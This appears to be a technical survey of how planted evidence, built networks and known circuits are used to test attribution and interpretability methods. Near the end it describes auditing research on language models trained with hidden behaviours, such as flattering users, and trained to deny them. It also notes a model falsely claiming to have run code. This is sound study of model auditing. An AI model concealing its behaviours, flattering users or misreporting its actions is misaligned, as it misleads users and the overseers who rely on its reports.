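Interventions show which evidence a trained network relies on. A tester who controls the training data can instead alter the data before training, so that no model can score well without one known piece of evidence. High accuracy is then a good reason to believe that the model uses this evidence. The tester usually adds a mark to real inputs, such as a watermark on a photograph. This mark is the intended rationale, although it would be a shortcut in an ordinary dataset.

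Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps would reveal that a cancer detector relies on a timestamp in the corner of the X-ray. If it puts a timestamp on every X-ray that shows a tumour and on no others, the detector may be able to reach high accuracy using either the timestamp or the tumour, so its accuracy wouldn't show which one it uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) solve this problem by making the original evidence unreliable before they add a mark.

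### Capping the accuracy of the original evidence

For a task with two labels, the procedure is as follows.

1. Go through the inputs and keep each label with probability r. Otherwise flip it.
2. Add a mark that depends on the new label, for example a timestamp on every X-ray whose new label is "cancer".
3. Train a model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on held-out inputs altered in the same way.

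With r = 0.8, 1,000 X-rays would on average look like this if half of them show a tumour:

| | Timestamp, new label "cancer" | No timestamp, new label "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 400 | 100 |
| No tumour | 100 | 400 |

A model that recognises every tumour but ignores the timestamp gets 800 of the 1,000 right. It can't do better, because the flips are random and nothing in the original image indicates which labels changed. Memorising the flips in the training data doesn't help with new images. If r is below one half, the model does better by always giving the opposite answer, which is right with probability 1 − r. The expected accuracy of any model that uses only the original features is therefore at most

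p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With more than two labels, the tester sets a probability for each change from an old label to a new one, and p* is the largest of these probabilities.

A model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using the mark, because it has no other way to be so accurate. The accuracy assumption usually lacks this premise.

### Which part of the input can carry the evidence

The reference annotation has to cover every place where the mark could make a difference. If q(m, x) is the input x after the alteration m, Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of m as the set of features that it changes:

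φ_m(x) = { i : q(m, x)_i ≠ x_i }

The joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the alterations in the dataset, including those that belong to the other label.

The union is necessary because the absence of a mark is also evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network may answer "negative" because there is nothing at the top. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the empty top edge, which would be scored as a mistake if only the bottom watermark were annotated. When only one class has a mark, the evidence in the other class is the empty place where the mark would have been. If the mark's position varies, the region includes every possible position.

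The definition also covers changes that a dataset's maker might overlook. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software that generates time series by adding a pattern to background noise and records the pattern's time window as the reference. Baer states the accuracy assumption explicitly and warns that it can fail if the generation process leaves other differences between the classes.

Normalisation can cause such a difference. Suppose each series has 100 noise values with a standard deviation of 1. In class A the pattern adds 1 to each of 30 consecutive values, while in class B it goes up and down and averages zero. If the software then subtracts each series' mean, the other 70 values in class A fall by about 0.3. The average of those 70 values then distinguishes the classes about 99% of the time, although all 70 lie outside the recorded window. Under the definition above, the effective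 region would be the whole series, because every value has changed.

### Ruling out a lucky score

On a finite test set, a model that ignores the mark can exceed p* by luck. With N test inputs, the probability that such a model reaches an accuracy of p or more is at most

Σ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)^(N − n), summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N

Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of classes, 100 per class. If r = 0.5, a model that ignores the mark should get about 100 of the 200 right. The probability that it gets at least 190 right, an accuracy of 95%, is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If r = 0.8, it should get at most about 160 right, and the probability that it gets at least 172 right, an accuracy of 86%, is at most 1.8%.

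In the second case, one or two of every 100 networks that ignored the mark and used the original evidence perfectly would still reach 86% by luck. A larger test set solves this. With 1,000 images, the probability is below 1 in 100,000. The bound also assumes that the tester didn't use the test images to choose between versions of the model.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Accuracy above p* shows that the model uses the mark to some extent. With r = 0.8, for example, a model that follows the timestamp in half of the images and the tumour in the other half would be right 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% of the time. Near-perfect accuracy indicates almost exclusive reliance on the mark only when r = 0.5, because the original features then give no information about the new label.

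Even then, other features can help a model detect the mark. The claim in the appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper that features outside the joint region cannot contribute to high performance is therefore too strong. For example, one of their alterations darkens the centre of a photograph. The centre's normal brightness depends partly on the brightness of the rest of the picture, so a network might detect the darkening more accurately by comparing the two. The surroundings would then be a suppressor variable, and a faithful heatmap would give them some importance.

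The guarantee also doesn't establish which part of the region the model uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on synthetic images with planted evidence in the centre and at the edge. The network was 100% accurate but used only the evidence at the edge. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes brain scans with artificial lesions, in which the label depends on the lesions' shape. Each scan contains three to five lesions of the same shape, and the reference marks all of them, although one may be enough to predict the label.

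### Heatmaps for networks that have to use the mark

Zhou and colleagues tested five heatmap methods on photographs of birds. They trained 100 networks, each to distinguish two similar species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, with r = 0.5. Images in the positive class received one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. In 70% of the runs, the network was more than 95% accurate. For these networks, the researchers measured the share of each heatmap's total absolute value that fell inside the joint region. They expected this share to be close to 100%.

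None of the methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. An evenly spread heatmap would have scored 40%, so SHAP clearly detected something. Some of the remaining 31% may be legitimate for the darkened centre, but it is much harder to justify for a watermark, which a network can detect without using the rest of the photograph.

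The methods often did better on images with a watermark than on images without one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. This is the bias-term pitfall from the graph benchmarks, so the low scores on unmarked images may not be entirely due to flaws in the methods. But the heatmaps for those images would still mislead a reader about why the network's output was "negative".

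Further experiments varied how much the networks relied on the alteration, or how visible it was. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration should get a larger share of the attribution. This happened consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more attribution than smaller ones, even when the networks used both. This is a drawback in practice because people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

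For r above 0.5, there is no agreed correct share. Zhou and colleagues derived a range from Shapley values, the averaging rule on which SHAP is based. Let M be the features in the altered region, O the remaining features, and a(·) the accuracy with only the named features available. The value of M is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to O:

v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(none) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

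For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M and O) are 1, a(none) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r, so v(M) is at least ½(1.5 − r). The values of M and O add up to 0.5, so M's share is at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% for r = 0.5, 70% for r = 0.8 and 50% for r = 1. In 120 further runs, all with more than 95% accuracy, SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. Gradients also followed the predicted range on images that had a watermark. For the other alterations, even SHAP's share showed no such trend.

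### Attention weights and selected words

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention weights was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than if it were spread evenly over all words.

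In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. One network put almost all its attention on those articles. This apparent success didn't persist when the researchers trained the same kind of network ten more times, although accuracy stayed above 97%.

The design of these networks may explain part of the failure. The network combines each word with its context before it applies the attention weights, so the numbers for "beer" can already contain information about the article in front of it. A high weight on "beer" could therefore pass on evidence from "the". This would explain how the network can be accurate while giving "beer" a high weight, but it would also mean that the weights don't show which words the network used.

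Two-part models, which select words before predicting the label, did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested two such models, set to select between 7% and 15% of the words. With one exception, the models selected nearly as many of the articles as this limit allowed and few other words. In the harder version, one of the two models often selected articles that had nothing to do with the label and missed some that did. The design ensures that the prediction comes from the selected words, but some of those words may not affect it.

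### Planted backgrounds and pasted objects

Earlier benchmarks added evidence for a model to use but did not limit how accurate it could be using other evidence. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues placed birds on sky backgrounds and dogs in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell them apart. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animals. The researchers concluded that it had learned to use the background, and scored heatmaps against a mask that gave the background all the importance and the animal none.

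Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. This is the "use A or B" problem. The 97% shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that it ignored the animals. Images of birds in the bamboo forest would have shown whether the network followed the animal or the background when the two conflicted.

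The shape of the mask can also reveal the object. Cutting a dog out of an image leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background, and a network could recognise the dog from that outline. A heatmap that highlights everything except the dog may therefore come from a network that uses the dog's shape.

Adebayo and colleagues also used a second reference, which weighted the background mask by the same method's heatmap for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. VarGrad, a variant of the gradient method, scored highest, but it scored only 0.075 against the plain mask. The second reference mainly tests whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal, so a method that merely traced the texture of the bamboo could score well.

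*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) came closer to guaranteeing that only the intended evidence gives high accuracy. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for each combination, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a network that used only the objects would name the scene correctly 10% of the time. This balance serves the same purpose as label reassignment. The scene network was 94.0% accurate on the full images, 95.5% on scenes without the objects and 9.8% when grey replaced the scene.

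They then compared how much attribution each method gave the object in the two networks. A method whose output doesn't depend on the network gives the same heatmap for both, so the difference is zero. Guided Backpropagation's attributions changed little between the networks, while Grad-CAM did best among the heatmap methods. Grad-CAM had scored badly on the CLEVR-XAI scenes, but the objects here were a third to half the size of the image, so its coarse resolution mattered less.

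Zhou and colleagues object to a second experiment in this work, in which Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of some scene classes and none of the others. If only bamboo forests contain a dog, both the dog and the bamboo predict "bamboo forest", so a network could rely on the bamboo alone. The data do allow this, but Yang and Kim had tested their networks by removing the dog. This lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, while a network trained with dogs in all ten classes lost only two points.

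Zhou and colleagues reply that the network may have failed only because the altered images were unfamiliar. That worry is reasonable for a grey background, but less so for a bamboo forest without a dog, because such an image is an ordinary photograph. The network probably did use the dog, even though the data didn't require it to.

### Leaving the original evidence intact

Random labels guarantee that a network uses the mark, but they make the task artificial because the birds or the reviews no longer help predict the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid this by reassigning labels in only part of the data. They enlarged three text datasets by 20% with copies of real texts and inserted invented words that determined each copy's label, whatever the original text said. In one version, the label depended on the order of two invented words. The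 researchers also added single words from these pairs to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that an invented word alone would not be a signal.

They then checked that the networks had learned the rule. Accuracy was at least 99.7% on test texts that all contained the invented words. Networks trained only on the original data got 50% on these texts, which confirms that the ordinary words didn't help there. On unaltered texts, average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. So the networks had learned to use ordinary words in most texts and the shortcut where it occurred, much as the horse classifier used source tags. Some of the most popular configurations of attribution methods gave poor results even for simple shortcuts. One configuration that earlier work had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a pretrained language network.

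*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a related idea, evaluating attributions against planted trigger patterns that change a network's predictions.

### Do the results carry over to natural evidence?

A watermark may attract attribution simply because it has sharp edges and stands out from the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer indicated the species. Those trained with a balanced watermark performed about equally well with and without it.

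The results of the five attribution methods hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, the watermarked area got about twice the image's average importance. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network came from the first or second group explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also gave the watermark more importance.

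Some of this attribution may be faithful, because even networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on images that contained one. But that doesn't explain why the methods barely distinguished networks that relied heavily on the watermark from networks that didn't. A high score on a planted watermark is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the tester also applies the method to a control network trained on data in which the watermark doesn't predict the label.

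The same doubt applies to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), which planted watermarks in different shares of the training images for a task with zebras and horses. When 25% of the training images had the watermark, adding it changed accuracy by only 3.6%, but it already had an average importance rank of about 2.3 among 12 image segments. The paper argues that attributions can reveal subtle behaviour that accuracy misses. The watermark's salience may account for part of that high rank, but not for how the rank changed with the training data, because the watermark looked the same throughout.

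Several recent benchmarks try to make the planted evidence or its surroundings more natural. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't predict the shape, so the paper argues that it is reasonable to assume the regions the network uses match the reference. This is the same argument as for CLEVR-XAI, and it doesn't rule out a network that uses only the corners of a square.

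Zhou and colleagues suggested using image generators to make more realistic marks. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues, 2026) does this for brain scans. The user chooses a healthy scan and a box, and the generator draws a lesion inside the box and leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. If the user picks the scans at random, the unchanged pixels carry no information about the label, so the guarantee that only the intended evidence gives high accuracy still holds.

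But the generated lesions imitate artificial ones, because the generators learned from healthy scans into which other researchers had inserted lesions made of smoothed noise. Wilming and colleagues say that the realism lies in the anatomy and the task, and that clinical use would require studies with expert readers. Some of the generated images also contain traces of the box or structures that don't look like lesions. A classifier could learn to recognise these instead of the lesions, and the guarantee would still hold because they lie inside the box.

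There is no such guarantee when the evidence is fully natural. *Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA, compares attributions with motifs, short stretches of DNA where experiments have shown that particular proteins bind. For CTCF, a protein with a strong signal, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method, where 1 is perfect. In other cases, the high attributions lay entirely outside the motif. Because nothing limited how accurate a network could be using the rest of the DNA, such a mismatch could mean either that the attribution method failed or that the network used something other than the motif.

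Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on pasted objects doesn't guarantee success on real images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This argument depends on the test being easy for that particular method. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025), who built a customisable synthetic medical dataset in *FunnyNodules*, add that such tests can't replace studies with people for judging clinical usefulness.

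Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train another one that has to use a known feature and check that their explanation method highlights it. The planted feature should resemble the artefact they are worried about in kind, size and visibility. This test shows whether the method can find such an artefact, but not whether the real model uses it. Developers also have to think of the artefact before they can test for it. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanation methods have often found spurious signals that people already suspected, but seem to do poorly on unexpected ones.

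## Building models whose basis is known in advance

Planting evidence in the data limits what an accurate network can use, but training still determines how the network uses it. A tester who also sets the network's weights knows its basis by design and doesn't have to infer it from accuracy.

### A network that needed only half of its evidence

*AttributionLab* builds models whose basis is known in advance because earlier synthetic benchmarks rest on the assumption that a model has learned the intended association once its performance peaks. That assumption is unsafe because of the Rashomon effect, in which models that perform equally well can rely on different features.

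The network that used only the objects at the edge demonstrated this problem. Its training data had only two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. After training, the network classified both correctly. The researchers then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network got both edge images right but only one of the two central images, which is no better than guessing.

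The experiment doesn't show how often networks ignore annotated evidence, since a network needs to learn only one difference to tell two images apart. The test may also have missed a small effect of the central objects on the network's scores, because it recorded only the predicted class.

### Detecting a colour with fixed weights

The researchers then built a network without training it. Each image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the task is to name the colour with the most pixels. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and compares the counts.

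The detector uses only ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0. For whole numbers, the first formula below returns 1 if x is greater than i, and the second returns 1 only if x equals N:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (r, g, b). The detector for the colour (R, G, B) combines three of these checks:

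C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

When the detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) receives a pixel of exactly that colour, the green value is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so the green check gives 1 − 0 = 1. Red and blue match too, so C = ReLU(1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 1. If the green value were 128, it would be greater than both 126 and 127, so the green check would give 1 − 1 = 0, and C = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 − 2) = 0.

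Later layers add up the 1s for each colour, and a final step called softmax turns the counts into probabilities. The reference annotation gives 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three and 0 to the background. Two properties justify these values. Sensitivity means that adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, so none is redundant. Symmetry means that these changes all have equally large effects.

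The symmetry holds for the counts, but some of the tested methods had to explain the probabilities, where it fails. Suppose the four colours have 12, 10, 5 and 3 pixels. Softmax gives the first colour a probability of 0.88. One more pixel of the second colour lowers this to 0.73, but one more pixel of the third lowers it by only about 0.001. So even when a network's weights are known, the correct reference explanation depends on which output is being explained.

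### Soft precision and recall

Let aⱼ be the attribution of pixel j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let gⱼ be its value in the reference. The two scores are

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Suppose an image has four pixels and the reference marks two of them with 1. If a method assigns scores of 1 and 0.2 to those two pixels and 0.3 and 0 to the others, its precision is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and its recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6, which gives an F1 score of 0.69.

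Precision is the mass accuracy measure of Arras and colleagues, computed from absolute values. Recall is stricter, because it reaches 1 only if every marked pixel gets the largest possible value. This requirement is reasonable when all the marked pixels matter equally, but it would unfairly penalize an explanation method when the trained network relies on only part of an object.

### What a single failure can refute

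Developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for a whole class of models. *AttributionLab* defines a method as faithful for a class at level γ if it scores at least γ on every model in the class. A single model with a lower score therefore refutes a claim of faithfulness at that level, while a score of γ or higher shows only that the tested model isn't a counterexample.

The researchers set γ to 0.5 and used the F1 score. The table shows how the settings affected the results. Occlusion covers one small area at a time, and IBA limits how much information passes through a chosen layer.

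| Method | Setting | F1 of at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | signs ignored | yes |
| DeepSHAP | positive or negative values only | no |
| LIME | pieces from the SAM segmentation program | yes |
| LIME | pieces from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | no |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | true background (20, 20, 20) as the neutral colour | yes |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | black (0, 0, 0) as the neutral colour | no |
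| Grad-CAM, IBA | positive values only, smoothed reference | yes |

People can hardly distinguish black from the true background, but the network can. Its designers added channels that respond to any colour other than those of the targets and the background, and connected them at random to the counting layers. These extra channels imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. A black starting image triggers them, which explains why Integrated Gradients failed. DeepSHAP also used a black starting image, which may partly explain its wrong signs.

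In a second task, the network counted white pixels on a black background and returned the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Black was therefore the right starting colour, and Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP had nearly perfect precision and recall. Integrated Gradients had also done much worse with a black starting image on the CLEVR-XAI scenes, so this weakness appears in a trained network as well.

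The extra channels also affected tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods by these tests and by their F1 scores. Adding the channels lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion test and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion test. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, and the designers chose how disruptive the channels would be. Still, the experiment shows that unnatural inputs can make these tests misleading even when nothing else about the network changes.

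### Transformers compiled from a program

A heatmap shows which parts of the input matter, but not what the network does with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out this internal computation, and they need a network whose internal steps are known to test their methods.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each position in a text separately, and the compiler turns these into small networks called MLPs. Others select certain positions and average their values, and these become attention heads.

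One program calculates, for each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the first step marks each "x" and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second step averages these marks up to each position and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP performs the first step and an attention head performs the second. Each position carries 14 numbers from layer to layer. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Anyone can therefore check whether a method correctly identifies the MLP as the component that recognises "x".

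Lindner and colleagues say that their models aren't necessarily realistic, although training could in principle produce such weights. Most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and each variable is stored in its own activations, whereas trained networks seem to store several features in the same ones.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) produced more realistic weights by training new transformers to follow the compiled ones. They wanted each new network to have a known circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task.

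An earlier technique, interchange intervention training, assigns each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, it replaces a component's activations with those from a run on another input and makes the same substitution in the program. For example, if the marks for "xacx" are replaced with those for "aaaa", the program returns 0 at every position, and the network is trained to do the same.

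This isn't enough, because components outside the circuit can still take part in the computation. Suppose the task is to calculate 3x + 2, and the network adds the outputs of three components that compute 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first belongs to the intended circuit. The network is always right, because the other two cancel out, and it passes every intervention on the first component. But replacing the second component's output alone changes the answer. During training, Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced the activations of a component outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output.

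They built 86 such models, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. They evaluated 16 of the 85 in detail. With the older technique, components outside the circuit often affected the output. The penalty eliminated these effects when the researchers replaced the components' activations with those from another input or with average values, but some components still had an effect when they used zeros instead. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

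The construction often fails. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used the same training for 30 more programs and kept only the 8 models that passed their check.

### What known circuits show about interpretability methods

When the circuit is known, researchers can measure whether a method finds the right connections. They usually use the AUC, here called AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks connections in the circuit above those outside it. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the effect, clearly beat a method that uses gradient-based training to find important components. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference. But the InterpBench models have unusually small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, and this may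 have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

A high AUROC can also overstate how well a method recovers a circuit. Tan and colleagues trained a graph network to find circuits, and its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946. When it could select no more connections than the true circuit contained, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. True circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of a model's connections, so about 6 of every 100 connections would belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.946, each of those 6 would rank, on average, below about 5 of the other 94.

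Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model. Researchers therefore usually check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace the signals from everything outside it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for the same task, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, using one model built with a known circuit and several ordinary models. For the ordinary models, the score is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes.

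| Method | Built model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

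Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects that exact patching measures directly. The version with integrated gradients did well everywhere. Exact patching was worse than random on the built model but best on GPT-2, so a tester who screened methods on the built model would have rejected the best one for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching was hurt by using fewer examples and testing connections one at a time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits in a later competition on the same benchmark.

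The two scores also measure different things, so the discrepancy doesn't have to come from the models. A set of connections can reproduce a model's behaviour even if the model uses different ones. Assuming otherwise repeats the accuracy assumption for a circuit instead of a whole model.

The behavioural score can also rank circuits wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits on four tasks in ordinary language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the usual score was higher for the circuit that matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts. On the InterpBench models, some altered circuits scored higher than the known one while reproducing much less of the behaviour. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacement of signals from outside the circuit, which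 changes the conditions in which the remaining components work. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected misrankings. Their own standard for the better circuit also replaces outside signals, so it too measures behaviour and doesn't directly identify the mechanism.

Researchers can also use known circuits to test explanations in words. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles and a short description. They then gave the circuits to language model agents, which could form and test hypotheses about each component. The best agent chose the right role for 79% of components, while always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. The descriptions were harder to get right, and the best average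 score was 0.59 out of 1. The researchers left out the well-known GPT-2 circuit because an agent might have remembered the published answer.

### Models trained to show a known behaviour

For large language models, researchers often settle for training a model to behave in a particular way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

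This is a weaker case than a compiled program because the researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not which internal changes produce the behaviour. Explanations are checked against a sentence such as "the model flatters users", which an investigator can work out by talking to the model, without learning anything about the mechanism. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many prompts for the models to complete, without looking inside them.

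How much the agent gained from tools that look inside the model depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into it. On models trained on documents and then given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then given the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). The behaviours were the same in both groups, so a tester can't judge how hard a behaviour will be to find just from knowing what it is.

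Such training can also make the tester's job too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained models with those of the original models and found clear traces of the training topic, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

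Even when a model is built to have a particular behaviour, researchers need to check that it does. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first screened the smaller AuditBench models for how clearly they showed their documented behaviour, and used seven of them. Their method trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it more easily. The method distinguished all seven from the model they were built from.

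### When a failure on a built model carries over

The main objection to all these tests is that built models are unlike trained ones. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its networks don't fully resemble trained networks, although they use the same kinds of layer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform only one task each, while a language model performs many.

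InterpBench defends its use of simple models as a worst-case analysis, on the grounds that a method that can't find the right circuit in such a model won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The same reasoning underlies Yang and Kim's easy tests with pasted objects, and it is convincing against a claim that a method works for any network. If Integrated Gradients can fail on a network that only counts coloured pixels, nobody should trust it on a medical image without checking the starting image.

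But a network that people find simple can still be hard for an explanation method. Exact patching failed on the built model and succeeded on GPT-2, at least by the behavioural score. A failure on a built model is therefore evidence about other networks only if they share its cause. A badly chosen starting image can make Integrated Gradients give misleading results on any network, and *AttributionLab* shows that the choice also changes which objects the method highlights for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Very small gradients, however, may be a side effect of the way Gupta and colleagues trained their models, so a gradient-based method that fails on InterpBench is worth testing on other models.

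Gupta and colleagues checked part of this directly. They trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, used ACDC to remove components from these networks, the InterpBench models and the compiled models, and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for the ordinary networks correlated more closely with those for the InterpBench models than with those for the compiled ones. This suggests that ACDC behaves similarly on InterpBench models and ordinary networks. It doesn't show that ACDC finds the right circuit in ordinary networks, because nobody knows what that circuit is.

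The best evidence that a method's success transfers to ordinary models comes from cases where researchers have established the answer by other means. Kane and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary language model. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the model reached 64% of the full-training score for false claims about running code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. These results support using the method to detect behaviours in ordinary models, but they don't reveal the mechanism behind those behaviours.

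Khan and colleagues tried to transfer explanations of a mechanism. They gave their agents a published circuit that the language model Llama-3-8B uses for addition, and the best agent explained 8 of its 10 components correctly. The reference, however, came from other researchers' analysis of a trained model. The agent's score therefore measures its agreement with that analysis, and both could be wrong about the same component.

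## Reading a match or a mismatch between explanation and reference

When a tester has set a network's weights by hand, a low score counts against the explanation method, because the tester knows what the network uses. With an ordinary trained network, the score depends on what the network uses and how well the explanation describes it, and the tester can't work out both of these unknowns from one score.

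### Four outcomes behind one score

Suppose an annotator outlines the intended evidence, and a tester scores a heatmap by mass accuracy, the share of the heatmap's summed values that falls inside the outline.

| | Explanation is faithful | Explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the intended rationale** | High score, which correctly favours the method | Low score, which correctly counts against the method |
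| **Model uses something else** | Low score, which wrongly counts against the method | Any score: high if the heatmap happens to cover the outlined evidence, low if it covers some other irrelevant area |

A high score can mean that the model and the explanation are both right, or that both are wrong. A low score fits every cell of the table except the one where both are right. The table also assumes that the annotation omits nothing, such as a suppressor variable.

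As with the model that used only the litter box, the ranking of two methods can reverse. Suppose a network computes its score for "cow" as

0.3 × C + 0.7 × M

where C is 1 if the photograph shows a cow and M is 1 if it shows a meadow. A cow in a meadow scores 1. Removing the cow lowers this to 0.7 and removing the meadow lowers it to 0.3, so a faithful heatmap puts 30% of its total on the cow. A rival method highlights whatever object stands out and puts 90% there.

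| Heatmap | Share on the cow | Share on the meadow | Score against an outline of the cow | Implied network score without the cow (true value 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Unfaithful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A tester who trusted the outline would choose the unfaithful method and then conclude that the network recognises cows by their bodies.

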